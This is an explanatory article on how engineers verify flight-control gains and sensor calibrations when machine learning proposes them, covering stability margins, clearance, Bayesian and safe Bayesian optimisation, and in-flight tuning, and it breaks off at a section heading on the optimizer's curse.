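# Verifying flight-control parameters and sensor calibrations chosen by machine learning

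## How engineers choose and check flight-control parameters

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers use the pilot's stick movements and sensor measurements of the aircraft's motion to calculate how far to deflect the elevator, ailerons and rudder. The formula they use is called the control law. Its designer must choose its parameters, which are gains (how strongly a surface reacts to an error), filter constants (how much noise the computer removes from a signal) and limits, for instance on the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Bad values can make a sound airframe sluggish, prone to oscillation or unstable. Engineers have long chosen the values by analysis and then checked them across the flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes, loads and attitudes in which the aircraft may fly. Machine learning can now do much of the search for good values, both for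 control-law parameters and for the calibrations of the sensors that feed the control law. The checks that decide whether the result is fit to fly were developed for values that people had worked out.

### A pitch loop and its two margins

Take a loop that controls pitch, the nose-up and nose-down motion. The computer compares the pitch rate that the pilot commands with the rate that a gyroscope measures, multiplies the difference by a gain K, and moves the elevator by that amount. The turning moment from the elevator is, to a first approximation, proportional to dynamic pressure, Q = ½ρV², where ρ is air density and V is airspeed. Double the speed and the same deflection produces four times the moment. Stability depends on the gain of the whole loop, which is proportional to K × Q, so the designer makes K vary inversely with Q:

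K = K_ref × Q_ref / Q

Here K_ref is a gain that works well at one reference condition, and Q_ref is the dynamic pressure there. The product K × Q now stays the same at every speed and altitude. A table or function that changes the gains with flight condition is called a gain schedule. Dionne (2022) explains that aircraft dynamics change a great deal across the flight envelope, so manufacturers make gains a function of something easy to measure, such as dynamic pressure. Real schedules are usually more complicated than the formula above. *Gain Scheduling*, from Bernhardsson and Åström's lectures at Lund University, includes an example of a pitch channel with several gains and filters that depend on airspeed, altitude and Mach number (speed divided by the speed of sound).

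A feedback loop becomes unstable when its corrections arrive so late that they push the wrong way. The sensors, computer, actuator and airframe each add lag. At one frequency the lags add up to half a cycle, or 180 degrees, and a correction meant to oppose the motion reinforces it instead. If the loop gain at that frequency is below one, the oscillation dies away, and if it is above one, the oscillation grows. Two stability margins measure how far the loop is from instability. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop gain at that frequency could rise before reaching one. The phase margin is the number of degrees of extra lag the loop could take at the crossover frequency, where the loop gain is exactly one, before the total lag there reaches 180 degrees.

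Engineers state gain margins in decibels. A ratio r is 20 × log₁₀(r) decibels, so a factor of 2 is about 6 dB, a factor of 4 about 12 dB and a factor of 10 exactly 20 dB. The pitch loop must meet the usual requirement of a gain margin of at least 6 dB and a phase margin of at least 45 degrees. *Achieving the Best Compromise between Stability Margins and Disturbance Rejection Performance* (Mansur, Lusardi and colleagues, 2009) traces these figures to the American military specification MIL-F-9490D and its successor, SAE AS94900. The requirement applies at the most critical configuration and flight condition, but each margin may fall by up to half when engineers test the effect of large uncertainties in the aircraft's response.

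Suppose the designer of the pitch loop had kept K constant, with a gain margin of exactly 6 dB at the reference speed. A 41 per cent rise in airspeed would double Q and the loop gain, using up the whole margin. The schedule prevents this but introduces a smaller problem, because K now depends on measured airspeed. If the airspeed reading is 10 per cent low, the computed Q is 19 per cent low and K is 23 per cent too high, which uses up 1.8 of the 6 dB. Lag reduces the phase margin in the same way. With a crossover at 3 radians per second, about a quarter of a second of additional delay uses up all 45 degrees.

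### From aerodynamic model to flight test

*New Analysis Techniques for Clearance of Flight Control Laws* (Selier, Fielding and colleagues, 2004) describes how European manufacturers developed and checked flight control laws. It draws on a joint project between research institutes, universities and firms that included Airbus, BAE Systems and EADS. The process had five phases: desktop design and simulation, piloted simulation, tests on a rig with real hardware (the "iron bird"), formal clearance, and flight test. Clearance is the analysis that shows a control law meets its criteria across the flight envelope and for all allowed values of the uncertain parameters, which are physical quantities that the designer does not choose and does not know exactly. This analysis uses evidence from the first three phases. An analysis run costs much more in each phase than in the one before, so finding a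 weakness during desktop work costs far less than finding it on the rig.

Engineers start with a model of the aircraft. They get its aerodynamic coefficients, each with a range of possible error, from wind-tunnel tests, computation and earlier flights. Mass and centre of gravity also vary, but engineers can usually define that variation well because they know how much fuel the aircraft burns and what it can carry. The full model is nonlinear, so doubling an input does not generally double the response. Because stability margins are defined for linear systems, engineers pick a set of flight conditions, find the steady flight state at each one, and approximate the equations there with linear ones that hold for small disturbances. This process, called linearisation, produces a simpler model for each flight condition.

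They then choose gains for each of the simple aircraft and join them into a schedule, by interpolating or by using the nearest design. In the pitch loop, the designer sets K_ref and then looks for conditions where the 1/Q rule fits badly, such as near the speed of sound, where the elevator's effectiveness no longer depends on dynamic pressure alone. A higher gain holds the aircraft steadier in gusts but leaves less stability margin. Software has helped engineers balance the two for years. Mansur and colleagues, who work on US Army helicopters, let an optimiser adjust the parameters to meet a list of stability and handling specifications, and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) has its own program for the same job. Engineers still choose the form of the control law and the criteria, and decide which results to believe.

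Selier and colleagues state the main question of clearance as "In which region of the flight envelope is the aircraft safe to fly?" Engineers traditionally answer it with a grid, listing a few values for each quantity that matters and computing the margins for every combination. For the pitch loop, five speeds, four altitudes, two masses and two positions of the centre of gravity make 80 cases, and each further uncertain parameter multiplies the number. At each point in the envelope, engineers look for any violation and for the worst combination of uncertain parameters. They then repeat the analysis with errors in the airspeed signal that drives the schedule. Other criteria cover handling, such as whether heavy-handed piloting could set off an oscillation.

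A design can fail a case and still be cleared. Selier and colleagues point out that the margin boundaries come from practical experience, not theory, so a small violation may be acceptable after further study. Their criteria also allow some slow instabilities, because a motion that diverges slowly enough is harmless. If a failure is not acceptable, the engineers change the control law or restrict the flight envelope. In every case, they must give their reasons in the clearance report.

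Engineers then use nonlinear simulation to check cases that the linear models leave out, such as an elevator reaching its maximum rate or travel, or a hard pull on the stick that carries the aircraft past its limits. The fighter model in the European project had limits of 29 degrees angle of attack and 7 g. Engineers tested it by simulating a full backward pull on the stick, once over three seconds and once almost instantly, to see whether the control law kept the aircraft within both limits.

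Simulation can also catch a schedule that is stable at every fixed flight condition but becomes unstable as conditions change. Engineers normally design as if each condition were permanent, which is sound as long as conditions change slowly. Bernhardsson and Åström illustrate the problem with an example that Shamma and Athans published in 1991. The system has a resonance whose frequency depends on one parameter. The scheduled controller gives the same well-behaved response, with good margins, at every fixed value of that parameter. But when the parameter oscillates at 2 radians per second, roughly twice the resonance frequency, the system becomes unstable. Dynamic pressure seldom changes that fast compared with an aircraft's pitching motion, but checking a grid of fixed conditions can't rule the problem out.

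Next, pilots try the control laws in a simulator. Before flying new control laws on a Cessna Citation, Weiser, Milz and colleagues at the DLR put the pilot in a cabin on the end of an industrial robot arm (*Flight Testing Advanced Control Functions on a Passenger Aircraft*, 2024). These sessions test handling and whether a control law switches on without a jolt. A smooth switch matters because a safety pilot may disconnect and re-engage experimental software several times in one flight.

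Flight testing comes last and can reveal few problems if the earlier work was done well. Karlsson (2024), in *Development and Flight Testing of an Automatic Flight Control System*, checked an autopilot for a light twin-engined aircraft with automated linear and nonlinear assessments across the flight envelope, then with hardware in the loop. The first flights, in 2016, led to no major changes.

Engineers calibrate sensors in a similar way. They compare the raw reading with a trusted reference at chosen conditions and fit a calibration, which maps that reading to the physical quantity. They then check the calibration at other conditions, again relying on a limited set of points.

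### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that the design meets the requirement, while validation means checking that the requirement itself, or the model behind the calculation, is right. Civil manufacturers use "verification and validation" for what the military calls clearance. Computers are good for verification because they can test a design against a requirement thousands of times. Weiser and colleagues regard flight tests as the most reliable way to validate new requirements.

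Mansur and colleagues did both kinds of validation on a research version of the Black Hawk helicopter. They first checked whether their model predicted the margins correctly. With a baseline set of gains installed, they fed automated oscillations of steadily changing frequency into the controls in flight and measured the margins from the response. The model did not fully match the measurements at first, so they used the flight data to calculate a gain correction and a time-delay correction for each axis and applied them to the model. The table compares the corrected model with the flight results.

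| Axis | Gain margin, model | Gain margin, flight | Phase margin, model | Phase margin, flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 11.4 dB | 9.2 dB | 48.9° | 49.8° |
| Roll | 7.3 dB | 7.0 dB | 54.6° | 53.4° |
| Yaw | 13.2 dB | 5.5 dB | 56.1° | 47.1° |

The model and the real helicopter agree closely in roll and tolerably in pitch. In yaw, the model predicted that the gain could rise by a factor of 4.6 before instability, but the actual limit was 1.9. Verification against the model alone would have comfortably passed the yaw loop on a 6 dB requirement that it missed in flight. The team traced the gap to a dynamic mode missing from the model, so checking a finer grid of points would not have helped.

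The team then tested the requirement itself, because experience with another Army helicopter, the CH-47F, had suggested that pilots could be satisfied with smaller margins. They optimised one design to the standard margins and a second to smaller ones, which allowed it to resist disturbances better. Two pilots flew both designs. They found the standard design more natural and predictable, while the relaxed one felt nervous and led them to over-control slightly. Tests with two pilots in one helicopter at low speed are weak evidence for a rule that covers whole fleets, but no calculation of margins could have provided that evidence.

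### What manual analysis yields besides the numbers

Before the main clearance begins, engineers vary the uncertain parameters one at a time to see which of them affect stability. After working on a pitch loop, they know, for example, that the position of the centre of gravity has a large effect and a small error in drag has almost none. They also have a physical reason for each choice. They reduce K as dynamic pressure rises because the elevator becomes more powerful, and a colleague who has never seen the program can check that argument on paper.

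The same knowledge helps engineers recognize when a result is suspicious. If a gain rose with airspeed over some narrow band, an engineer who understood the 1/Q rule would look for a mistake in the data before accepting the schedule, however good the computed margins were. The yaw result above prompted this kind of inquiry. Mansur and colleagues explained the result and also concluded that their phase margin predictions would remain accurate as long as the yaw crossover stayed below 4.5 radians per second, so they knew where they could keep using a flawed model. The final table of gains includes none of this, so if a search produces only the table, someone has to notice that the rest is missing.

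The manual process takes time. Dionne calls gain scheduling extensively proven, but slow and costly. Selier and colleagues say that industry can already clear its control laws, but wants the same reliability with less effort, or more reliability for a reasonable effort. Computers already produce analysis data quickly, but the few combinations that matter can be obscure and are hard to find. The European Commission's transport research database, TRIMIS, makes a similar assessment of COFCLUO, a later project on civil aircraft, and describes the traditional baseline as a grid over the parameters with a finite number of test manoeuvres.

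I think the word "finite" is where the real weakness lies.

During clearance, engineers check only selected points. Margins of 7 dB at Mach 0.8 and Mach 0.9 do not establish the margin at Mach 0.85. Uncertain parameters are usually tested at the ends of their ranges, but the worst case may lie in between. Engineers use physical judgement to decide where to test. The aerodynamics change smoothly over most of the flight envelope, and engineers add points where they know, roughly, that this stops being true. Their judgement can be wrong, and aircraft have crashed after passing conventional analysis. Some mathematical methods cover whole regions at once, but they have their own drawbacks.

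### Three places for learning

How much of this process survives depends on what the learning produces and when it stops.

In the simplest case, a learning algorithm chooses fixed numbers before flight, and nothing on board learns. The algorithm proposes K_ref, the entries of a schedule, or the coefficients of a calibration curve, and engineers load them into a control law whose form they already understand. The result has the same form as a manual design, so engineers can run the whole clearance on it wherever the numbers came from. But they have to rely more on that clearance, because they no longer have the understanding they used to build up by designing manually. They also have to clear the design on cases that the search did not already exploit.

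A learned function on board, such as a neural network, might take in airspeed, altitude and angle of attack and output the gain, or even the elevator command. The function stays fixed in flight, so engineers can still test it at any point they like. But they can no longer use a short formula like 1/Q to argue that it behaves well between tested points, because the output of a network with thousands of internal numbers may change sharply between them. Much of the work therefore goes into defining the range of inputs for which the function is meant to work, checking its behaviour throughout that range, and designing simple on-board checks that take over when it leaves its bounds.

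When a controller keeps learning in flight, its parameters can change after takeoff, so engineers cannot clear the final values beforehand. They have to examine the rule that updates the parameters, the data that could cause bad updates, and the limits on how far the parameters may change. Weiser and colleagues flew one such controller on the Citation. It updated its model of the aircraft 1,000 times a second and retrained its control policy 20 times a second so that it could adapt after a failure. The team had no standard verification and validation procedure for a self-learning controller, so it used what it could from the methods for the campaign's other control laws and devised the remaining tests itself.

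## How machine learning searches for control-law parameters

An engineer who tunes a control law by hand picks some gains, runs a simulation, looks at the result and picks again. Bayesian optimisation automates the choice by fitting a statistical model to the trials so far, then using the model's predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next trial. The method suits problems in which each trial is slow, costly or noisy, such as a large batch of simulations or a flight. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) trace the method to 1964 and its first use on robot hardware to 2007, when researchers tuned a robot's gait. They reviewed 110 papers in which teams had used Bayesian optimisation to tune real hardware.

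The search keeps the form of the control law fixed and changes only its parameters, usually fewer than ten, so tens of trials can be enough. A neural network that learns to fly from scratch may need millions.

### Stating the problem

The engineer first chooses the parameters and their ranges. In the pitch loop, for example, the only parameter might be the reference gain K_ref, with changes measured in decibels. If the hand-designed value leaves a gain margin of 12 dB, the search may be allowed to vary K_ref from −6 dB (half the hand-designed value) to +6 dB (double).

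The engineer next defines the objective, a number computed from each trial that should be as small as possible. Here a trial is a simulated flight through random turbulence, and the objective is the typical difference between commanded and measured pitch rate, in degrees per second. Gusts push the nose about when the gain is low, and the loop amplifies sensor noise and starts to oscillate when it is high, so the objective should be large at both ends of the range and smaller somewhere between them. Two flights with the same gain give slightly different values because the turbulence differs.

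Finally, Stenger and colleagues separate the constraints that engineers can calculate beforehand from those they can only measure in a trial. Gain margin can be calculated because it falls by one decibel for every decibel added to K_ref, and the 6 dB requirement rules out anything above +6 dB before the search begins. The nose's overshoot after a sharp stick input may depend on actuator limits, so the search has to measure it in each trial and fit a second statistical model to the results.

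This stage matters because the search will sacrifice any requirement the engineer leaves out if doing so improves the score. Stenger and colleagues give the example of a controller tuned to use as little energy as possible. Without a limit on the tracking error, the best solution is to set every gain to zero.

### From trials to predictions

The statistical model is nearly always a Gaussian process, which gives every candidate value a predicted mean and a standard deviation. It rests on the assumption that similar parameter values produce similar costs. A function called the kernel expresses how similar. A common choice is

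k(x, x′) = s² × exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

where s is how far the cost typically strays from its average, and ℓ, the length scale, is the distance over which costs stay alike. After a number of trials with measured costs y, the prediction at a candidate x is

μ(x) = m + kᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹(y − m)

σ²(x) = s² − kᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k

Here m is the average cost expected before any trial, k lists the kernel values between x and each trial, K holds the kernel values between the trials, σₙ is the standard deviation of the noise, and I is the identity matrix. The predicted mean μ is m plus a weighted sum of how far each trial's cost departed from m, with nearby trials weighted most. The standard deviation σ is smaller near past trials. For fixed s, ℓ and σₙ, it depends only on where the trials were, so a surprising result does not widen it unless the engineer or the software also revises those values.

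An acquisition function turns the two predictions into a choice. One of the simplest is the lower confidence bound:

score(x) = μ(x) − β × σ(x)

The search next tries the candidate with the lowest score. A score can be low because the model predicts a low cost or because its prediction is very uncertain, and β sets the balance between the two. Stenger and colleagues prefer more elaborate formulas without such a setting, but report that comparisons between formulas are inconclusive across tuning tasks.

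### Four trials on the pitch loop

Suppose the engineer sets m = 2.0, s = 0.5, σₙ = 0.1, ℓ = 4 dB and β = 2, and allows seven candidates spaced 2 dB apart. The first two trials, at the ends of the range, give costs of 2.4 at −6 dB and 2.2 at +6 dB.

The hand-designed gain, 0 dB, is 6 dB from each trial, so the kernel value between it and each trial is 0.32 of the maximum. After a small correction for noise, the model adds about 0.31 of each trial's departure from the average, so the predicted cost at 0 dB is now 2.0 + 0.31 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 2.19. The standard deviation there has fallen only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.45. The table gives the predictions for all seven candidates, as mean ± standard deviation, and their scores.

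| Change in K_ref | After 2 trials | Score | After 3 trials | Score | After 4 trials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 dB | 2.38 ± 0.10 | 2.19 | 2.38 ± 0.10 | 2.18 | 2.38 ± 0.10 | 2.19 |
| −4 dB | 2.35 ± 0.25 | 1.85 | 2.16 ± 0.18 | 1.80 | 2.23 ± 0.16 | 1.90 |
| −2 dB | 2.26 ± 0.40 | 1.46 | 1.88 ± 0.17 | 1.53 | 1.94 ± 0.16 | 1.62 |
| 0 dB | 2.19 ± 0.45 | **1.29** | 1.72 ± 0.10 | 1.53 | 1.69 ± 0.09 | 1.51 |
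| +2 dB | 2.17 ± 0.40 | 1.37 | 1.79 ± 0.17 | **1.44** | 1.65 ± 0.09 | **1.47** |
| +4 dB | 2.18 ± 0.25 | 1.68 | 2.00 ± 0.18 | 1.64 | 1.86 ± 0.11 | 1.65 |
| +6 dB | 2.19 ± 0.10 | 2.00 | 2.19 ± 0.10 | 1.99 | 2.17 ± 0.10 | 1.98 |

After two trials, the lowest score is at 0 dB, mainly because that point is farthest from the gains already tested. The third trial therefore uses 0 dB, the hand-designed gain, and returns a cost of 1.7. The model now predicts a slightly higher cost at +2 dB than at 0 dB, but the prediction at +2 dB is less certain, which gives that point the lower score. The fourth trial, at +2 dB, returns 1.6.

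The lowest score is then at +2 dB again, so the rule would repeat that trial to average out some noise. The lowest score among the untested candidates is 1.62, at −2 dB. Even that optimistic estimate is only 0.03 better than the 1.65 predicted at +2 dB, so the engineer can reasonably stop. Most teams stop after a fixed number of trials or once the improvement is good enough. The search has raised K_ref by 26 per cent and left a gain margin of 10 dB.

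The cost to use from here on is the predicted 1.65 rather than the measured 1.6. Stenger and colleagues advise choosing the tried parameter value with the lowest predicted mean cost, because the lowest of several noisy measurements is usually low partly by luck. They also advise starting with four more trials than there are parameters, which would be five here, more than this example used.

The model's estimates depended heavily on the assumed length scale of 4 dB. Software normally estimates the length scale from the same few trials, and Stenger and colleagues warn that early estimates can be poor. If a gain of +3 dB excited a vibration in the fuselage, the true cost would have a narrow spike there. None of the four trials would reveal the spike, and the model's standard deviation there would still be about 0.1.

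A gain schedule needs a value of K_ref for each flight condition. Instead of running a separate search for each one, the engineer can use contextual Bayesian optimisation, which treats the condition as an extra input to the Gaussian process. In the pitch loop, that input would be dynamic pressure. A trial at one dynamic pressure then informs the predictions at neighbouring ones, and the search returns a gain schedule that gives the best K_ref as a function of dynamic pressure.

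### Tuning a parafoil landing

The European Space Agency funded AI4GNC, a study of machine learning for guidance and control that tried this kind of search on an industrial problem. The Spanish firm SENER Aeroespacial led it with three universities. *Enhancing the Guidance, Navigation, and Control of Autonomous Parafoils Using Machine Learning* (Hewing, Gramlich and colleagues, 2023) describes the results. The test case came from Space Rider, a reusable European spacecraft designed to glide to its landing site under a parafoil, a steerable wing-shaped parachute. The simulated landing was set in Yosemite Valley because of its awkward winds, and the craft had to touch down within 150 m of the target at a vertical speed below 3 m/s.

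The parameters were high-level ones, such as where to place waypoints and when to switch from one phase of the approach to the next, rather than inner-loop gains like K_ref. The team evaluated each setting with a Monte Carlo campaign, a batch of simulations in which winds and other disturbances vary at random. Engineers already use such campaigns to validate guidance software, so the tool fitted into their existing work. The average over a batch is still noisy, and halving the noise takes four times as many simulations.

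The team wrote all the relevant constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on how signals behave over time. Software then calculates a "robustness degree" for each one, which is positive if the flight met the requirement and negative if it did not. For the touchdown limit, a landing at 2.4 m/s would score +0.6 and one at 3.5 m/s would score −0.5. A Gaussian process can use this score much better than a pass or fail, because it measures how close each flight came to the limit. In most cases, however, the team found temporal logic more elaborate than necessary, since an engineer could have written the same simple condition directly.

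Before turning to the parafoil, the team measured how reliable the search was on two toy problems, a mass on a spring and an inverted pendulum. These were quick enough to simulate that the team could repeat whole searches, 100 times for each algorithm in the spring example, and run several million simulations in all. Bayesian optimisation did well, and its exact settings made little difference. Results depended much more on how the problem was formulated, such as whether parameters were on a logarithmic scale and how the cost function treated outliers.

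On the parafoil, the search became less reliable as the noise and the number of parameters grew. With six parameters, the settings it found were generally satisfactory, but the team thought they were probably near local minima, points better than their neighbours but not the best available. This is unsurprising, because testing seven values of one parameter takes seven trials, while testing every combination of seven values for six parameters takes 117,649. The searches never failed badly, which is somewhat reassuring, but these results are reported only qualitatively and every landing was simulated.

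Hewing and colleagues built the tool so that it "informs, rather than dictates" a result to the engineers. It plots the fitted Gaussian process so they can see how the cost changes with each parameter. A long fitted length scale indicates that a parameter has little effect on the cost. The plots restore some of the understanding that engineers gain from manual tuning, but they don't show the physical reasons for these effects. In one case, the engineers used the search to guide the hand-tuning of penalty settings in a new guidance method, which greatly improved on the original settings. The team also ran the search in reverse to look for the worst case.

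### Other ways to propose the numbers

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of parameter sets. It scores each one, discards the worst, and makes new ones by combining and slightly altering the best. This takes many more trials than a Gaussian process does, so each trial must take little time and effort. For small unmanned aircraft, Bazzocchi, Warwick and Suleman (2025), in *Automatic autopilot tuning framework using genetic algorithms and system identification*, ran the trials in simulation. They first used system identification to fit a simplified model of the aircraft to flight data. They then adjusted their simulated controller until its commands closely matched those of the real autopilot, ran the genetic algorithm, and confirmed the tuned parameters in flight. Matching the controllers is easy to overlook, but a gain tuned in simulation may not work in flight if the real autopilot applies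 it differently, for example through a filter that the simulation lacks.

Reinforcement learning improves a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and reward. In tuning, an action can be a change to the gains. Junell, Mannucci and colleagues (2017) used this approach on a four-rotor drone in *Self-tuning Gains of a Quadrotor using a Simple Model for Policy Gradient*. Learning without any model takes many real trials, so they let the algorithm learn from a simple model of the drone. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) write that model-free reinforcement learning still needs a lot of data and has no built-in guarantee, whereas Bayesian tuning needs few trials and keeps whatever properties the controller's structure already provides.

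Some reinforcement-learning algorithms produce a fixed set of gains. Others produce a policy, a learned function that runs on the aircraft and changes the gains from moment to moment.

A large language model can also propose gains. An engineer gives it the control law, the requirements and the results of past trials as text, and it replies with new gains. A program simulates them and adds the results to the text for the next round. The model can draw on textbook knowledge, such as the fact that extra delay in the loop calls for a lower gain. With a Gaussian process, this would have to be inferred from trials. But the language model does not calculate a standard deviation from stated assumptions, so its proposals come with no error bound that anyone can check. It can also produce a fluent reason for a bad gain. An engineer has to check that reason, and the gains need clearance regardless.

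### Trying only what looks safe

Every search described so far may propose bad values along the way. These waste only computing time in simulation but could destroy a real aircraft. Engineers still have good reason to tune on the real aircraft, because models leave things out. For example, the model of the Army's research Black Hawk showed a yaw margin that the real aircraft lacked, and a search that used only the model would have treated that margin as room for improvement.

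Stenger and colleagues distinguish three approaches to bad trials. Ordinary constrained optimisation requires only that the final answer meets the constraints. Methods for "crash constraints" allow some trials to fail and learn from them, which may suit a cheap drone that can survive a fall. Safe Bayesian optimisation requires every trial to be safe. The best-known method of this kind is SafeOpt, introduced in 2015. Stenger and colleagues credit Berkenkamp and colleagues with bringing it into control and robotics in 2016, and it has since been used to tune quadrotors, drive systems and walking robots.

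SafeOpt starts from at least one setting known to be safe. It fits a Gaussian process to measurements of a safety quantity that must stay high, then calculates a lower bound on that quantity, μ − βσ, for every candidate setting. It may try only candidates whose bound is above the safety threshold. Among these, it considers those that might be the best and those at the edge of the permitted set whose results might show that more of the range is safe. It tries the one with the most uncertain prediction. Each good result can then enlarge the permitted set.

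Suppose the safety measurement in the pitch loop is the damping ratio, which is zero if an oscillation never dies away and about 0.7 if it dies away almost at once. The engineer requires at least 0.5, and the hand-designed gain gives 0.70. For a gain 2 dB higher, the model predicts 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.05. With β = 2, the lower bound is 0.62 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.52, so the higher gain can be tested in flight. With β = 4, the bound falls to 0.42 and the gain is ruled out. The data are the same in both cases, so the safety of the next flight depends on how β is chosen.

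### The smoothness constant behind the bound

There is a proven way to calculate β. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use the formula

β = B + (R/√λ) × √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ))

where R limits the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance assumed in the Gaussian process, K again holds the kernel values between trials, and δ is the probability of failure that the engineer accepts. All of these are known or have a plain meaning. The difficulty is B. It is an upper limit on the "norm" of the unknown function, a measure of how large and how wiggly the function is in relation to the kernel. A function with rapid ups and downs has a large norm, and a gentle one has a small norm.

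No amount of flight data can confirm that B, the assumed upper limit on the function's norm, is large enough. Two functions can agree at every tested gain while one dips sharply between those gains and so has a larger norm. Measurements can therefore establish a lower limit on the norm but not an upper one. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that lets an engineer derive an upper limit from ordinary knowledge of a system.

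In practice, people don't use the formula. As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt had set β by a rule of thumb, usually to a constant 2, 3 or 4, which gives up the guarantee. To test how often the resulting bounds fail, the team generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each, and checked whether the true function stayed within two standard deviations of the prediction everywhere. On average, the function left this band in 2,727 of the 10,000 cases. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the rule must have worked far better for some functions than for others. The test was hard because the samples came from only a quarter of the range over which the team checked the bound, but a valid bound has to hold over the whole range.

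They then ran the whole SafeOpt search 10,000 times on one such function and counted the runs that included an unsafe trial.

| How the team set β | Runs with an unsafe trial, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Constant β = 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula, with B guessed at 2.5 (true value 10) | 1,338 |
| Formula, with B at its true value of 10 | 0 |

With δ set at 1 per cent, a valid bound should allow no more than about 100 bad runs. The guessed B produced 13 times as many, even though the team was using the proven formula. These rates would not carry over to an aircraft, because the function was artificial and the safety threshold lay close to its average value, which made a good part of the range unsafe. On an aircraft, though, the formula's guarantee would still depend on a correct B, and nothing in the search's output would show that B was wrong.

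Teams have successfully tuned real quadrotors and robots with β set to a constant by rule of thumb, and Stenger and colleagues acknowledge that this can still produce usefully cautious behaviour. They also cite a team that reported safety violations because the Gaussian process had the wrong settings. An engineer who wants fewer bad trials may well accept a constant β, but it can't support a promise to a flight-test safety board that no trial will be unsafe.

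If B is set very high, the lower bound falls so far that no new candidate passes, and the search stays stuck at its starting point. *PACSBO* (2024) describes the same trade-off and offers an algorithm that doesn't need the norm in advance. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately over-estimates the norm from data and proves a safety theorem for the resulting search. Fiedler and colleagues object to estimates of this general kind because the data must come from trials, which on a real aircraft must already be safe.

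### A limit on slope instead

Their own solution is to base safety on something that engineers can judge. A Lipschitz constant L is the steepest slope that a function can have. If the damping ratio changes by at most 0.05 per decibel of gain, then L is 0.05. The new method, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation or LoSBO, also needs a limit E on the measurement error. After measuring a value y at one gain, it permits any other gain at distance d for which

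y − E − L × d ≥ h

where h is the safety threshold. The proof takes two steps. The true value at the tested gain is at least y − E, because the error is at most E. Moving a distance d can lower it by at most L × d. So the true value at the new gain is at least h.

In a pitch-loop example, the measured damping ratio is 0.70, the error limit is 0.04 and the threshold is 0.5. If the maximum slope L is 0.05 per decibel, the search may go up to 3.2 dB from the tested gain, but only 1.6 dB if L is 0.10.

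The Gaussian process still helps to choose which permitted gain to try, but it no longer determines which gains are permitted. A poor length scale or a badly chosen β can therefore slow the search down but cannot make it unsafe. LoSBO's safety guarantee is also absolute, whereas SafeOpt's holds only with a chosen probability. The original SafeOpt already required a known L, so LoSBO drops one doubtful assumption and adds only the limit on noise. However, LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's proof that the search will explore properly, although the team saw no such failure in its experiments.

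Safety now depends on L, the bound on the steepest slope. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and leaves practitioners to judge each case. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* replies that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. Both points seem fair. From data alone, L is no easier to establish than a norm, because a steep stretch can also go undetected between two tests. But an engineer who understands the pitch loop can calculate how damping varies with gain in the linear model, allow for the uncertain parameters, and justify the result to a colleague. Nobody can yet do that with a norm. If L comes from a simulation, though, the safety of the flight trials depends on the same model that the team was flying to avoid relying on,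 and a missing dynamic mode like the Black Hawk's could make the true slope steeper than the calculated one.

### Tuning gains between manoeuvres

NASA has studied a quicker way to tune gains in flight, without a Gaussian process or a safety bound. The method in Grauer (2021), *A Learn-to-Fly Approach for Adaptively Tuning Flight Control Systems*, works back from the response the engineer wants to the gains. The pilot makes a small stick movement lasting about ten seconds. The software fits a simple model of the aircraft and controller together to the recorded motion, and uses it to find the damping ratio and natural frequency of the pitching motion. It then changes each gain by 10 per cent in turn, with a new manoeuvre each time, to measure how strongly that gain affects both values. It uses these sensitivities to calculate a change to all the gains at once that should remove the remaining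 error. This is the Gauss–Newton method, a standard technique for fitting and optimisation that is much older than machine learning.

Grauer tested the method on a simulation of a model aeroplane with a 6.3-foot wingspan. Without feedback, the aeroplane's pitching motion had a damping ratio of 0.8 and a frequency of 7.3 radians per second. The aim was to lower these to 0.7 and 5.0 to make the aeroplane easier for a remote pilot to fly. The method adjusted two gains, one on angle of attack and one on pitch rate. After five manoeuvres, which gave 65 seconds of data, the identified values were 0.690 ± 0.038 and 4.990 ± 0.180, both within 2 per cent of their targets.

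The method also estimates the uncertainty in each gain. The pitch-rate gain was 0.044 ± 0.005, and the angle-of-attack gain was −0.038 ± 0.046, which is indistinguishable from zero. An engineer would conclude that the angle-of-attack gain contributes almost nothing here and could perhaps be removed. The sensitivities, however, are accurate only near the gains where they were measured. Those measured at the start predict a frequency of about 5.9 radians per second at the final gains instead of 5.0, so the method remeasures them as it goes.

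The method is fast because it follows the local slope, but this means it can miss a better setting elsewhere in the range, and it can diverge if it starts too far from a good one. It has no equivalent of the permitted set in SafeOpt or LoSBO. Its main protection is that the test changes only reduce the gains, which Grauer preferred as a safeguard against large responses, but the update that follows can increase them. The method was also tested under mild conditions, on a simulated aeroplane that was stable before tuning began, with two gains to tune at one flight condition.

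Other researchers have tested their methods in real flights with small vehicles. *An Adaptive PID Autotuner for Multicopters with Experimental Results* (2022) describes a drone that flies a trajectory designed to excite all its possible motions, so that every control loop is active and the software can adjust every gain. The method needs no prior model of the drone. The team compared the result with a finely tuned autopilot on a separate test trajectory, in simulation and in flight.

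Left running in service, such a tuner would become a controller that keeps learning in flight.

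## Why the best-scoring result tends to be overrated

Whichever method proposes the gains, the engineer picks the setting that scored best, and that score probably overstates how good the setting is. The pitch-loop search allowed for this by using the predicted cost of 1.65 instead of the measured 1.6, a small correction after only four trials. After a thousand trials, a bad design can meet a requirement by luck alone.

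*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. It shows that even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the recommended project is too high on average.

### How selection favours lucky errors

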